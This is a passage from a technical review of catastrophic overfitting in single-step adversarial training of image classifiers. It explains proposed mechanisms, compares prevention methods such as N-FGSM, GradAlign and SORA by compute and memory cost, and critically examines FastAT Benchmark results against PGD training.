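These observations are correlations, although a collapse, a recovery and a second collapse are stronger evidence than a single collapse. Kim and colleagues then changed the training to check several points along each step and use the nearest one that caused an error. This prevented the collapse and kept distortion at zero, which supports their view that the fixed step size is the problem.

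The method also made the perturbations smaller on average, but this does not explain its success on its own. FGSM-RS still collapsed when its budget was set to match the new method's average perturbation in each epoch. Two methods with the same average perturbation can therefore differ in stability, depending on how they distribute it among the images. This does not contradict Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who had shown only that a sufficiently small fixed step is stable at 8/255.

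### Why the change is so sudden

An explanation based on curvature must also account for how robustness can vanish within a hundred batches. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) proposes a feedback loop. When the decision boundary is slightly distorted, the attack lowers the loss on some examples instead of raising it. Lin calls these abnormal adversarial examples. Training on them distorts the boundary further, which creates more of them.

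Lin counted these abnormal examples during FGSM-RS training at a budget of 16/255, where the collapse came in the ninth epoch, and found that their number was closely linked to the onset of the collapse. The count alone almost restates the problem, because an attack that lowers the loss has failed by definition. But Lin also found that suppressing the abnormal examples during training can prevent the collapse, which is evidence that they help to cause it. This explanation is compatible with that of Kim and colleagues, and adds a reason why the collapse is so fast.

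Pan describes the collapse as a drift of the weights in a direction that the training loss barely registers. The evidence comes from comparing the current weights $w$ with their running average $\bar{w}$, which changes more slowly. While the network with the current weights collapsed, the network with the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then evaluated networks on the straight line between the two:

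$$w(s) = \bar{w} + s\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

After the collapse, robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value between $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, while the training loss, with the attack recomputed at every point, changed by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that training puts almost no pressure on the weights along this direction, so random noise in the updates can move them out of the robust region with nothing to move them back.

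This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training favors the collapsed network. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy doubled, and in their four-filter network the FGSM loss fell as the PGD loss rose tenfold. The disagreement may come partly from Pan's use of strong label smoothing, which takes 40% of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all ten classes. This keeps the loss from falling below about 1.44, while a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. Because this range is so narrow, a 7.5% change is less negligible than it sounds.

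The intervention is also less decisive than the measurements. Resetting the weights to their average rescued a run of Pan's own training method, even when the reset came at a fixed epoch with no detector. The same idea failed on plain FGSM, the method on which Pan had measured the drift. Pan attributes this failure to a persistent direction in plain FGSM's drift, which eventually pulls the average along. Pan thus seems to concede that something steadily pushes the weights toward collapse, at least in the simplest case. Random drift also doesn't easily explain the recovery that Kim and colleagues saw after epoch 45, since it would rarely lead back to the robust region.

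### Features shared between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) describe the collapse in terms of the features a network uses to recognize images. A cross-class feature helps identify several classes, as wheels do for cars and trucks. To measure how much a network relies on these features, they calculated each feature's average contribution to the correct class's score over the adversarial images of that class. They then computed the cosine similarity between these averages for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. With ten classes and each pair counted in both directions, the maximum total is 90.

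In multi-step training at 8/255, this score was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. It was 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting in single-step training. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting cross-class features is a mechanism of the collapse.

The evidence does not show that losing these features causes the collapse. The study compared one network at epoch 10, at its most robust point and after the collapse, but did not try to preserve the features during single-step training. Networks trained without any attack also score much lower than adversarially trained ones, although their scores were measured on unaltered images. Low scores may therefore be common to networks that are not robust, whatever the reason.

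Researchers also disagree about whether the collapse is related to robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness on new images during long multi-step training. Wei and colleagues explain both by the same forgetting, and Lin also sees a common tendency to memorize training patterns. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat them as separate. With the alignment penalty, their networks never collapsed in up to 200 epochs, but longer runs still lost a little robustness on the test images. Robust overfitting also leaves the network robust on its training images, while catastrophic overfitting removes robustness there too. This makes a single mechanism less likely but does not rule out a shared contributing cause.

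### What makes a collapse more likely

Larger perturbation budgets are the clearest risk factor on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Training at a larger budget than the one used for testing can improve multi-step training, but *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that it doesn't help plain FGSM or FGSM-RS, because both collapse.

**Larger steps** have a similar effect at a fixed budget. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) deliberately triggered the collapse with a step of 14/255, well above the recommended 10/255. It also grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient size and trained a separate network on each group. As the step grew, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. This experiment directly varied the training data, but images with large gradients may also be harder to classify in other ways.

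Pan also found that, within a single run, the network lost its robustness early on images where the correct class scored only slightly above the next highest-scoring class. Images lost robustness in a similar order in a second run with different random numbers (a rank correlation of 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

Longer training can reveal a collapse in robustness that would not appear in a short run, as in the 60-epoch runs on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, Kim and colleagues' network collapsed only after epoch 49.

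The effect of the dataset is hard to predict. At 8/255, FGSM-RS stayed robust on CIFAR-10 but lost its robustness on SVHN, even though the SVHN runs had half as many epochs and digits seem the easier task. The ImageNet results show that the choice between a zero and a random start can also depend on the data.

**The architecture** matters too, but there is little evidence that small networks are safer. The four-filter network collapsed even though it was neither deep nor rich in parameters. It did so at a budget of 10/255, where FGSM-RS also fails with a ResNet-18, so the result doesn't show whether small networks tolerate larger or smaller budgets than large ones. A developer training a compact model for a device would have to test what budget that model tolerates.

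## Ways to prevent the collapse and what they cost

If a single large step causes the collapse by jumping over a peak in the loss, a trainer can change the step, penalize curvature, start the attack from a better point, or stop before the network collapses. Many of these fixes use two passes per batch, as FGSM-RS does. A few take as much computation as multi-step training, and some need memory in proportion to the training set's size.

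Tuning adds computation. Four runs at two passes per batch take as much computation as one run of PGD-7, so a method that needs several runs to find a working setting may save none. *SORA* makes this argument and supports it with tests on PathMNIST, a set of about 90,000 small microscope images of tissue in nine classes. Several methods that work on CIFAR-10 collapsed there, both at their recommended settings and at others. The developers of a rival method ran these tests, although one of them, Mohammad Hossein Rohban, also helped develop ZeroGrad, which did poorly in the tests.

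### Changing the noise and the step size

N-FGSM draws its random start from a range twice as wide as the budget, takes a full step, and does not clip the result back to the budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}(-2\varepsilon,\, 2\varepsilon)$$

N-FGSM needs no extra pass and stores nothing. Each pixel value can change by −ε to 3ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. At a budget of 8/255, the mean absolute change is 10/255 and the root mean square is 12.2/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. N-FGSM therefore avoids the collapse with larger perturbations than those that cause it in plain FGSM. *SORA* points out that this does not fit the explanation that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller.

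A collapsed network withstands some step sizes but not others, which the group calls "epsilon overfitting" and attributes to training perturbations that vary too little in size or direction. With N-FGSM, the variety must be mostly in direction. The random changes to an image's 3,072 values average out, so the perturbation's overall length varies by only about 1% from image to image.

N-FGSM also works at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where FGSM-RS collapses, it reached 61.2% clean accuracy and 29.2% under PGD-10. On PathMNIST, however, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.9% at the recommended settings. Halving the step size raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same change lowered its PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%.

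ZeroGrad ignores the pixels where the gradient is smallest. Suppose the loss has slope $g$ at one pixel value and bends downward with curvature $c$. A step of size $s$ then changes the loss by about

$$s\,|g| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,s^2$$

With invented values of $s = 8$ and $c = 0.02$, a slope of 0.20 raises the loss by 0.96, but a slope of 0.05 lowers it by 0.24. Moving the second pixel makes the attack weaker. ZeroGrad sets such small gradient entries to zero, so these pixels keep their random starting values, and moves the others by twice the budget. (FGSM-RS collapsed with a step that long.)

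This method needs no extra pass and almost no extra memory, but its cutoff, set by a parameter $q$ between 0 and 1, is hard to choose. The recommended values are 0.35 for CIFAR-10 and 0.45 for CIFAR-100. On PathMNIST, no tested value gave more than 16.4% accuracy under PGD-10.

MultiGrad, from the same developers, replaces the cutoff by computing the gradient from three random starts and moving only the pixels whose gradient sign agrees in all three. This takes two extra passes and, if the three copies go through the network together, three times the memory for activations. A device could avoid the extra memory by running the copies one after another and keeping only the signs. MultiGrad is less sensitive to its settings, but it still collapsed at 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

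Kim and colleagues search along the FGSM step for the nearest misclassified point, a method the FastAT Benchmark lists as SSAT. The search runs a forward pass for each of the $c$ evenly spaced points it tests. These passes need no stored activations, so the search adds training time but uses almost no extra memory. It can only choose among the points it tests. Pan and Yao found that models trained with SSAT were 13 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-50.

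Adaptive step sizes avoid the search. ATAS, the method proposed in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, takes shorter steps on images with large gradients. It keeps a running average $v_i$ of the squared gradient length for each training image and uses the step

$$\alpha_i = \frac{0.02\,\varepsilon}{0.01 + \sqrt{v_i}}$$

ATAS uses a step close to 2ε when an image's gradient is tiny, and the step falls to ε when $\sqrt{v_i}$ reaches 0.01. It needs no extra pass and stores one number per image, or 200 KB for CIFAR-10. In the *SORA* tests on CIFAR-10, ATAS reached 41.9% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. At 12/255, its mean accuracy was 12.1% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so some runs had probably collapsed.

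### Adding a term to the loss

GradAlign is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty for low gradient alignment. It trains on

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty takes a lot of computation because it contains gradients. To reduce the penalty, the trainer has to compute how these gradients change with the weights, which means backpropagating through an earlier backward pass (double backpropagation). One input gradient takes two matrix multiplications per layer, one forward and one backward. Differentiating the result takes two more for each of these multiplications, for a total of six, the same as two ordinary passes. The penalty needs this at two points, so it adds four passes to the two that FGSM-RS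 already takes.

Pan and Yao found that GradAlign took 2.95 times as long to train as FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10, close to the estimated factor of three. On the larger images of Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took 10.0 hours, longer than the 7.9 hours for multi-step PGD training. It also needs more memory, because it has to keep the intermediate values of both gradient computations until the final backward pass. On PathMNIST, it reached at most 8.7% accuracy under PGD-10 across five penalty strengths.

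ELLE, short for Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement, tests linearity without computing any gradients for the penalty. It draws two random points $x_1$ and $x_2$ within the budget, picks a third point $x_3 = (1-u)\,x_1 + u\,x_2$ between them, and compares the loss there with a straight-line estimate:

$$E = \Big(L(x_3) - (1-u)\,L(x_1) - u\,L(x_2)\Big)^2$$

For the curved loss in the earlier example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the ends of the step and $x_3$ the midpoint. The loss is 0.20 at both ends, so a straight line between them would give 0.20 at the midpoint, but the actual loss there is 1.80. The penalty is therefore $(1.80 - 0.20)^2 = 2.56$, compared with zero for the straight loss.

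With the recommended penalty weight of 1,000, a small gap of 0.01 produces a penalty of 0.1, while the gap in the example produces one of 2,560. *SORA* warns that too high a penalty weight can make the network's weights overflow.

ELLE adds three forward passes and an ordinary backward pass through them. It avoids double backpropagation but has to store the activations for three more versions of the batch. In the *SORA* tests, ELLE took twice as long as SORA and used three times the memory. Unlike most older methods, it did not collapse on PathMNIST, where its PGD-10 accuracy was between 39% and 44%. But the weights that worked best there lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. ELLE can also be unstable. Pan and Yao found that its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points over three CIFAR-10 runs.

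AAER acts directly on the abnormal adversarial examples that Lin described, those on which the attack lowers the loss. If a batch of $m$ images contains $n$ of them, the added term is

$$\lambda_1\,\frac{n}{m}\,\Big(\lambda_2\,A + \lambda_3\,\max(B - C,\ 0)\Big)$$

Here $A$ is the average drop in the loss on the abnormal examples. $B$ is the average squared change in the network's outputs on these examples from the start to the end of the step, and $C$ is the same average for the normal examples. The recommended weights are 1, 1.5 and 0.15. If 16 of 128 images are abnormal and their loss drops by 0.5 on average, the first part adds $0.125 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.094$ to the loss. The term is zero when there are no abnormal examples, so it doesn't restrict a network that is training well.

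AAER compares outputs that the attack and the weight update already compute, and Pan and Yao measured about the same time and memory use as for FGSM-RS. However, AAER has three weights, so it needs more tuning. On PathMNIST, it reached 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at the recommended settings. With six of nine other combinations of settings, the network assigned every image to the same class, and its accuracy was 18.64% with or without an attack. The best combination reached 32.6% under PGD-10.

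### Starting from a better perturbation

A single attack step can be stronger if it starts from a perturbation that is already harmful. FGSM-PGI stores each training image's perturbations from earlier in training and starts the next attack from them. Each image gets several attack steps over the course of training but only one per epoch, so the attack still takes one pass per batch.

FGSM-PGI needs extra storage because it keeps a perturbation for every training image. One perturbation for a CIFAR-10 image takes 12 KB in 32-bit numbers, so all 50,000 take 614 MB. For the 100,000 larger images of Tiny ImageNet, the total is 4.9 GB. Pan and Yao found that FGSM-PGI used 1.15 GB more than FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 and 14 GB more on Tiny ImageNet (18.57 GB instead of 4.56 GB). The increase is about twice the size of a full set of perturbations on CIFAR-10 and three times on Tiny ImageNet, so their version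 probably keeps more than one value per pixel.

Storing perturbations is a poor fit for small devices because the memory required grows with the training set. Smaller batches reduce the memory needed for activations but not for the stored perturbations. On a phone with 0.8 GB free for training, 614 MB of perturbations would leave little room for anything else. Storing them as 8-bit numbers would reduce them to 154 MB, the same size as the images.

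Moving the perturbations to flash storage frees working memory, but the device then has to read and rewrite each one every epoch. This comes to about 18 GB of writes over 30 epochs, and flash memory wears out with writing. A device that learns from a stream of sensor data would also gain little, because newly recorded images have no past perturbations to reuse.

Per-image storage is more reasonable for a small training set. For 500 images the size of CIFAR-10's, it takes 6 MB. A phone can easily hold that, but it is 19 times the working memory of an STM32F7.

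FGSM-UAP avoids storing a perturbation for each image by starting from a few universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. Each takes up 12 KB at CIFAR-10 size, so a hundred would fit in 1.2 MB. Pan and Yao measured peak memory use of 1.40 GB on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.39 GB for FGSM-RS.

Both methods also add a consistency term to the loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* gives it as ten times the mean squared difference between the network's output scores at the starting point $x_0$ and at the adversarial point:

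$$10 \cdot \frac{1}{C}\,\big\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x_0)\big\|_2^2$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Training through both sets of outputs takes up to one more pass. Both methods took about a third longer than FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10. The term compares only the two ends of the step, so it does not rule out a peak in between. The curved loss in the earlier example has the same value at both ends, and if the output scores there also matched, the consistency term would be zero.

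### LIET, adaptive ℓp-FGSM and SORA

LIET (2025) also uses a consistency term but stores no perturbations for individual images. The term measures the difference between predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For predicted probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, this divergence is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ from $M$ plus half that of $Q$ from $M$. It is zero when the predictions agree and does not depend on the correct label.

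According to Pan and Yao, LIET prevents the collapse by removing label information during training. This presumably targets label leaking, in which a network infers the correct label from the perturbation. Under AutoAttack, LIET reached 49.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 26.64% on CIFAR-100 and 19.88% on Tiny ImageNet. It used barely more memory than FGSM-RS but took about 37% longer on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 50.5%, six points below FGSM-PGI's. Pan and Yao helped develop both LIET and FGSM-UAP, so they are comparing their own methods with others, although they have published the code and settings.

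Adaptive ℓp-FGSM, proposed in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, changes the shape of the step. FGSM moves every pixel equally far, however small its gradient. The new step makes the distance depend on the gradient $g$:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

This is FGSM at $q = 1$, while at $q = 2$ each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient. Values close to 1 differ only mildly from FGSM. At $q = 1.03$ ($p \approx 34$), a pixel whose gradient is a hundredth of another's still moves 87% as far.

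With a fixed $p$ of 32 or more, CIFAR-10 training at 8/255 still tended to collapse, while training with a small $p$ was stable but produced less robust models. Part of this difference may again be due to the size of the perturbation. Its root mean square is at most $\varepsilon\,d^{-1/p}$ for $d$ inputs, which gives 6.2/255 at $p = 32$. Plain FGSM training stayed stable up to 6/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, though with a different network.

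The adaptive version picks a new $p$ for every image. It measures how evenly the gradient is spread with the participation ratio, $PR_1 = (\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$, which is $d$ when all entries are equally large and 1 when only one is not zero. The angle θ between the gradient and its sign follows from $\cos\theta = \sqrt{PR_1/d}$. An uneven gradient gives a wide angle, and both changed sharply when networks collapsed. The method reduces the angle by a chosen share β:

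$$q = 1 + \frac{\cos\big((1-\beta)\,\theta\big)/\cos\theta - 1}{\Delta H}$$

The entropy gap $\Delta H$ is a second measure of how unevenly the gradient is spread. If $PR_1$ is half of $d$, θ is 45°. With β = 0.04, the target angle is 43.2°, and with $\Delta H = 1$ the formula gives $q = 1.031$, or $p \approx 33$. These calculations use the gradient FGSM has already computed, so training took only 2% longer than with plain FGSM.

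Under AutoAttack at 8/255, adaptive ℓp-FGSM reached 42.4% accuracy with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.7% for N-FGSM. At 16/255, the figures were 25.9% and 22.5%. With a ResNet-18 and the FastAT Benchmark's training setup, adaptive ℓp-FGSM reached 46.8%. Adding a noisy start and a consistency term raised that to 49.6%, but training then took 1.42 times as long as with plain FGSM.

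A control experiment suggests that most of the last gain does not come from the ℓp step. An ordinary FGSM step with the same two additions reached 49.3% on two of three seeds and collapsed on the third. The ℓp step did not collapse and had about three points more clean accuracy than the two stable control runs. Its main benefit here therefore seems to be stability, but three seeds are weak evidence for that. The β chosen for CIFAR-10 did not prevent a collapse on CIFAR-100, so β needs tuning too.

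SORA (2026) adjusts the length of the step by comparing two slopes along the FGSM direction. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the step, $s$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient at the end. The ratio

$$r = \frac{s^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

is 1 if the loss rises as steeply at the end as at the start, 0 if it has become flat, and negative if the loss is falling. For a quadratic loss, a step of size α gives the best step size as $\alpha/(1-r)$. In the earlier curved example, the slope is 0.8 at the start and −0.8 at distance 8, so $r = -1$ and the formula gives $8/2 = 4$. That is exactly where the loss peaks.

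In practice, SORA replaces the numerator with a fixed 0.02 (5.1/255), uses a running average $\bar r$ of the ratio, and limits the result to twice the budget:

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-\bar r}\right) \quad \text{for } \bar r < 1$$

SORA uses the step-size limit if $\bar r$ is 1 or more. At a budget of 8/255, it takes the longest step whenever $\bar r$ is above 0.68. If the loss is flat by the end of the step, it uses a step size of 5.1/255. SORA starts from random noise, moves each pixel by a random amount between 0 and α*, and does not clip the result to the budget.

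The gradient $g'$ takes almost no extra computation because it comes from the weight update, as in free adversarial training. SORA uses the ratio from one batch to set the step for the next, so it needs no extra pass and stores only one number between batches.

The table gives the AutoAttack results reported in *SORA* for a PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

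| Training | PathMNIST, clean / AutoAttack (%) | ImageNet-100, clean / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.5 / 0.4 | 16.0 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 / 1.9 | 49.4 / 15.5 |
| AAER | 81.4 / 1.9 | 48.3 / 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 / 35.5 | 57.3 / 18.6 |

SORA has a clear advantage on PathMNIST and a small one in robust accuracy on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, it used the longest step almost all the time, and its 48.6% accuracy under PGD-10 differed from N-FGSM's by an amount small enough to be due to chance. The adaptive step therefore seems to help mainly on data where simpler methods collapse. Removing the adaptive step lowered SORA's PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step sizes made almost no difference.

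The group's claim that one set of hyperparameters works everywhere needs some qualification. They chose the numerator and the averaging rate on PathMNIST, the dataset with the largest gain. Raising the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered PGD-10 accuracy there to between 20% and 24%, but the chosen values did transfer to the other datasets without further tuning.

### Stopping early with a PGD check

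The simplest protection leaves the training method unchanged. The trainer regularly attacks a few images with PGD, saves the weights while robust accuracy is good, and stops or goes back to those weights after a collapse.

The check takes little compute if it uses few images. In the FastAT Benchmark, running PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images takes about 10,000 image passes per epoch, while FGSM-RS training on the remaining 49,000 images takes 98,000, so the check adds about 10%. Using 128 images adds about 1.3%. With 128 images, the standard error at 45% accuracy is 4.4 points, which is small enough to detect a fall to near zero but too large to choose the best of several good versions.

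The check needs no more working memory than training does. The saved weights can go in flash storage, where those of a ResNet-18 take up about 45 MB. Weakening the attack to save time is risky, because PGD with three small steps missed the collapse in Pan's experiments.

Early stopping keeps a version of the network from before the collapse, but that version misses the rest of the training. In the control experiment for adaptive ℓp-FGSM, one run collapsed at epoch 37 of 100. Its best saved version, from epoch 33, reached 39.2% under AutoAttack, ten points less than the two runs that finished. The learning rate was probably still near its peak at epoch 33. At the larger perturbation budget of 16/255, FGSM-RS stayed well behind PGD-10 training even with early stopping. Early stopping also requires labeled images that the network doesn't train on, and a device may have few to spare.

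Another option is to switch temporarily to a stronger attack. *SORA* describes a method by Li and colleagues that starts PGD training when PGD accuracy drops and continues it until the network is robust again. The PGD checks take up most of the method's extra time.

A warning signal that takes less computation might reduce that overhead. *SORA* proposes PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the gradients at the start and the end of the attack step. Training already computes nearly everything PertAlign needs. In one run of plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. A trainer could save the weights regularly and run the PGD check only when PertAlign falls.

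### Which fixes fit in little memory

The table compares each fix with FGSM-RS. The pass counts follow from the descriptions above. The last column gives the increase in peak memory over FGSM-RS that Pan and Yao measured with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A dash means their benchmark does not include the method.

| Method | Extra passes per batch | Extra data to keep | Extra peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
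| N-FGSM | 0 | None | 0% |
| ZeroGrad | 0 | None | 0% |
| MultiGrad, 3 starts | 2 | Activations for 2 more batches, or only signs if run in turn | – |
| SSAT, $c$ points | $c$ forward passes only | None | 1% |
| ATAS step rule | 0 | 1 number per training image | – |
| GradAlign | About 4 | Intermediate values of 2 gradient computations | 45% |
| ELLE | Up to 3 | Activations for 3 more batches | 80% |
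| AAER | 0 | Network outputs at the start of the step | 0% |
| FGSM-PGI | Up to 1 | At least 1 perturbation per training image | 83% |
| FGSM-UAP | Up to 1 | A few shared perturbations | 1% |
| LIET | Up to 1 | Network outputs at the start of the step | 1% |
| Adaptive ℓp-FGSM | 0 | None | – |
| SORA | 0 | 1 running average | – |
| PGD-10 check, 1,000 images per epoch | About 0.2 | Copy of the weights, in storage | – |

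N-FGSM is the natural first choice when memory is tight, because it needs no extra memory and changes only a few lines of FGSM-RS. If it collapses, SORA is worth trying next and needs almost the same resources. Adaptive ℓp-FGSM, ZeroGrad and AAER also fit in limited memory, but they may take more runs to tune. FGSM-UAP and LIET suit a device with little memory if training can take longer. GradAlign, ELLE and FGSM-PGI are better run on a workstation.

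Any method that adds a full pass should also be compared with PGD-2, which takes three passes per batch, stores nothing extra, and is usually more stable than FGSM-RS.

Batch size can affect memory use more than the choice of low-cost method does. *SORA* reduced the batch from 128 to 32 images on CIFAR-10, which cuts activation memory by three quarters. With the smaller batch, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 48.7% to 46.0% for N-FGSM and from 48.6% to 46.4% for SORA. Clean accuracy fell by five to six points for both.

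## Results under strong iterative attacks

Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods come within half a point of multi-step training and take about 40% of the time. FGSM-RS is about seven points behind. These figures come from the FastAT Benchmark, for which Pan and Yao trained more than twenty methods in one codebase. The gap is much wider on some other datasets and also depends on the perturbation budget and the version of multi-step training used as the reference.

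### How the FastAT Benchmark works

Public leaderboards such as RobustBench rank finished models. A model can lead because of its training method, but also because it is larger, trained for longer or saw more data. Some leading entries used hundreds of millions of generated images. Pan and Yao kept everything except the method the same:

- **Network:** a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet.
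- **Training:** 100 epochs on a one-cycle schedule with batches of 128 images and no extra data.
- **Additions:** label smoothing of 0.4 and weight averaging.
- **Final network:** the saved version with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on images held out from training (1,000 for each CIFAR dataset, 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet).
- **Tests:** PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and CR Attack, a newer attack from the same research group.

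They repeated each run with three random seeds and recorded training time and peak memory. They do not state the perturbation budget in their description of the setup, but the results are close to those of other studies at 8/255.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\bar w$, and updates it after every batch:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

This averages the weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10. It smooths out short-term changes and takes almost no computation.

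### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows nine of the methods. FGSM-RS-CS is a 2023 variant of FGSM-RS designed to converge more smoothly, and NuAT penalizes changes in the network's outputs near each training image. The AutoAttack column includes the standard deviation over the three seeds.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Time (s) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
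| FGSM-RS | 77.66 | 48.27 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.07 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54 | 53.12 | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 1.95 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 55.97 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 54.63 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| SSAT | 84.80 | 51.46 | 38.33 ± 1.55 | 2,121 | 1.40 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 47.19 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 2.50 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 1.30 |
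| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 54.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 |

PGD training with weight averaging took 117 minutes, 3.7 times as long as FGSM-RS, but both used 1.39 GB of memory. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that using fewer attack steps saves time but hardly any memory.

N-FGSM is 4.7 points more robust than FGSM-RS, takes 2% longer to train and uses no extra memory. LIET is 1.4 points more robust than FGSM-RS-CS but takes 13 minutes longer to train. PGD training with weight averaging is half a point more robust than LIET but takes another 74 minutes. That half point is more than three times either method's standard deviation, so it is probably not due to the choice of seeds, but few applications would justify the extra time.

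### Which PGD result is the fair comparison

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but their results list PGD training both with and without it. The two versions differ by 6.2 points under AutoAttack, which is more than the difference between most of the single-step methods.

The single-step methods are most fairly compared with PGD training with weight averaging, because they also used averaging. The memory figures support this, since FGSM-RS and PGD training with averaging both used 1.39 GB, while PGD training without averaging used 1.30 GB. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

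On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods score higher than PGD training without averaging, one of them by only 0.01 points. None scores higher than PGD training with averaging, the fair reference, on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. If "PGD-AT" means that reference, the abstract's claim that well-designed single-step methods "can match or surpass PGD-AT robustness" is too strong for these two datasets, and "come close to" would be accurate.

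### What the choice of saved network hides

The spread of the FGSM-RS results suggests that choosing the best saved version hid at least one collapse. If two of the three runs scored the same, a mean of 43.09% and a standard deviation of 5.33 points imply two runs at about 46.2% and one at 36.9%. The low score is close to plain FGSM's 37.3%, so that run probably collapsed early too.

Weight averaging can also hide a collapse, because the averaged weights can stay robust after the current weights have collapsed. Averaging may well help unstable methods more than stable ones, although Pan and Yao argue that it gives no method an advantage because all of them use it.

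*SORA* reports weaker results for FGSM-RS. Its tests follow the setup of Wong and colleagues, mostly with three seeds, and many of the FGSM-RS networks finished training with no robustness. The table gives mean AutoAttack accuracy in percent at 8/255. SENet-18 is a ResNet-18 with added blocks that reweight its channels.

| Network | CIFAR-10: FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | PGD-10 | CIFAR-100: FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
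|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 42.48 | 43.95 | 46.15 | 0.00 | 21.75 | 22.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.15 | 43.96 | 46.46 | 0.00 | 21.81 | 22.93 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 0.00 | 45.26 | 47.17 | 0.00 | 23.74 | 25.20 |
| SENet-18 | 27.49 | 43.93 | 46.42 | 5.71 | 21.55 | 22.40 |

The 14.15% has a standard deviation of 20.01 points, which is exactly what results if two of three runs end at zero and the other at 42.45%. By the same reasoning, 6 of the 12 FGSM-RS runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, as did 11 of the 12 on CIFAR-100. The FastAT Benchmark lists 21.42% for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-100, but that is the accuracy of the best network saved during training, whereas the zeros come from the final network. A developer who uses FGSM-RS without a PGD check should expect the final network's accuracy.

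N-FGSM, in contrast, gives consistent results in both sets of tests. It is 1.9 to 2.5 points behind PGD-10 training in the CIFAR-10 columns above and 2.7 points behind in the FastAT Benchmark. The results agree even though the two studies used different code, schedules and training lengths, so this gap is probably the most dependable estimate of how far a simple single-step method falls behind PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10.

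### Where PGD testing misleads

SSAT's results show that a PGD test can be misleading. Under PGD-50, SSAT is three points more robust than FGSM-RS and five points more robust than PGD training without averaging, but under AutoAttack it is less robust than both.

The top of the ranking also depends on the attack. Seven single-step methods beat PGD training with weight averaging under PGD-50, LIET by 1.8 points, but none does under AutoAttack. Testing only with PGD-50 would have made single-step training look more robust.

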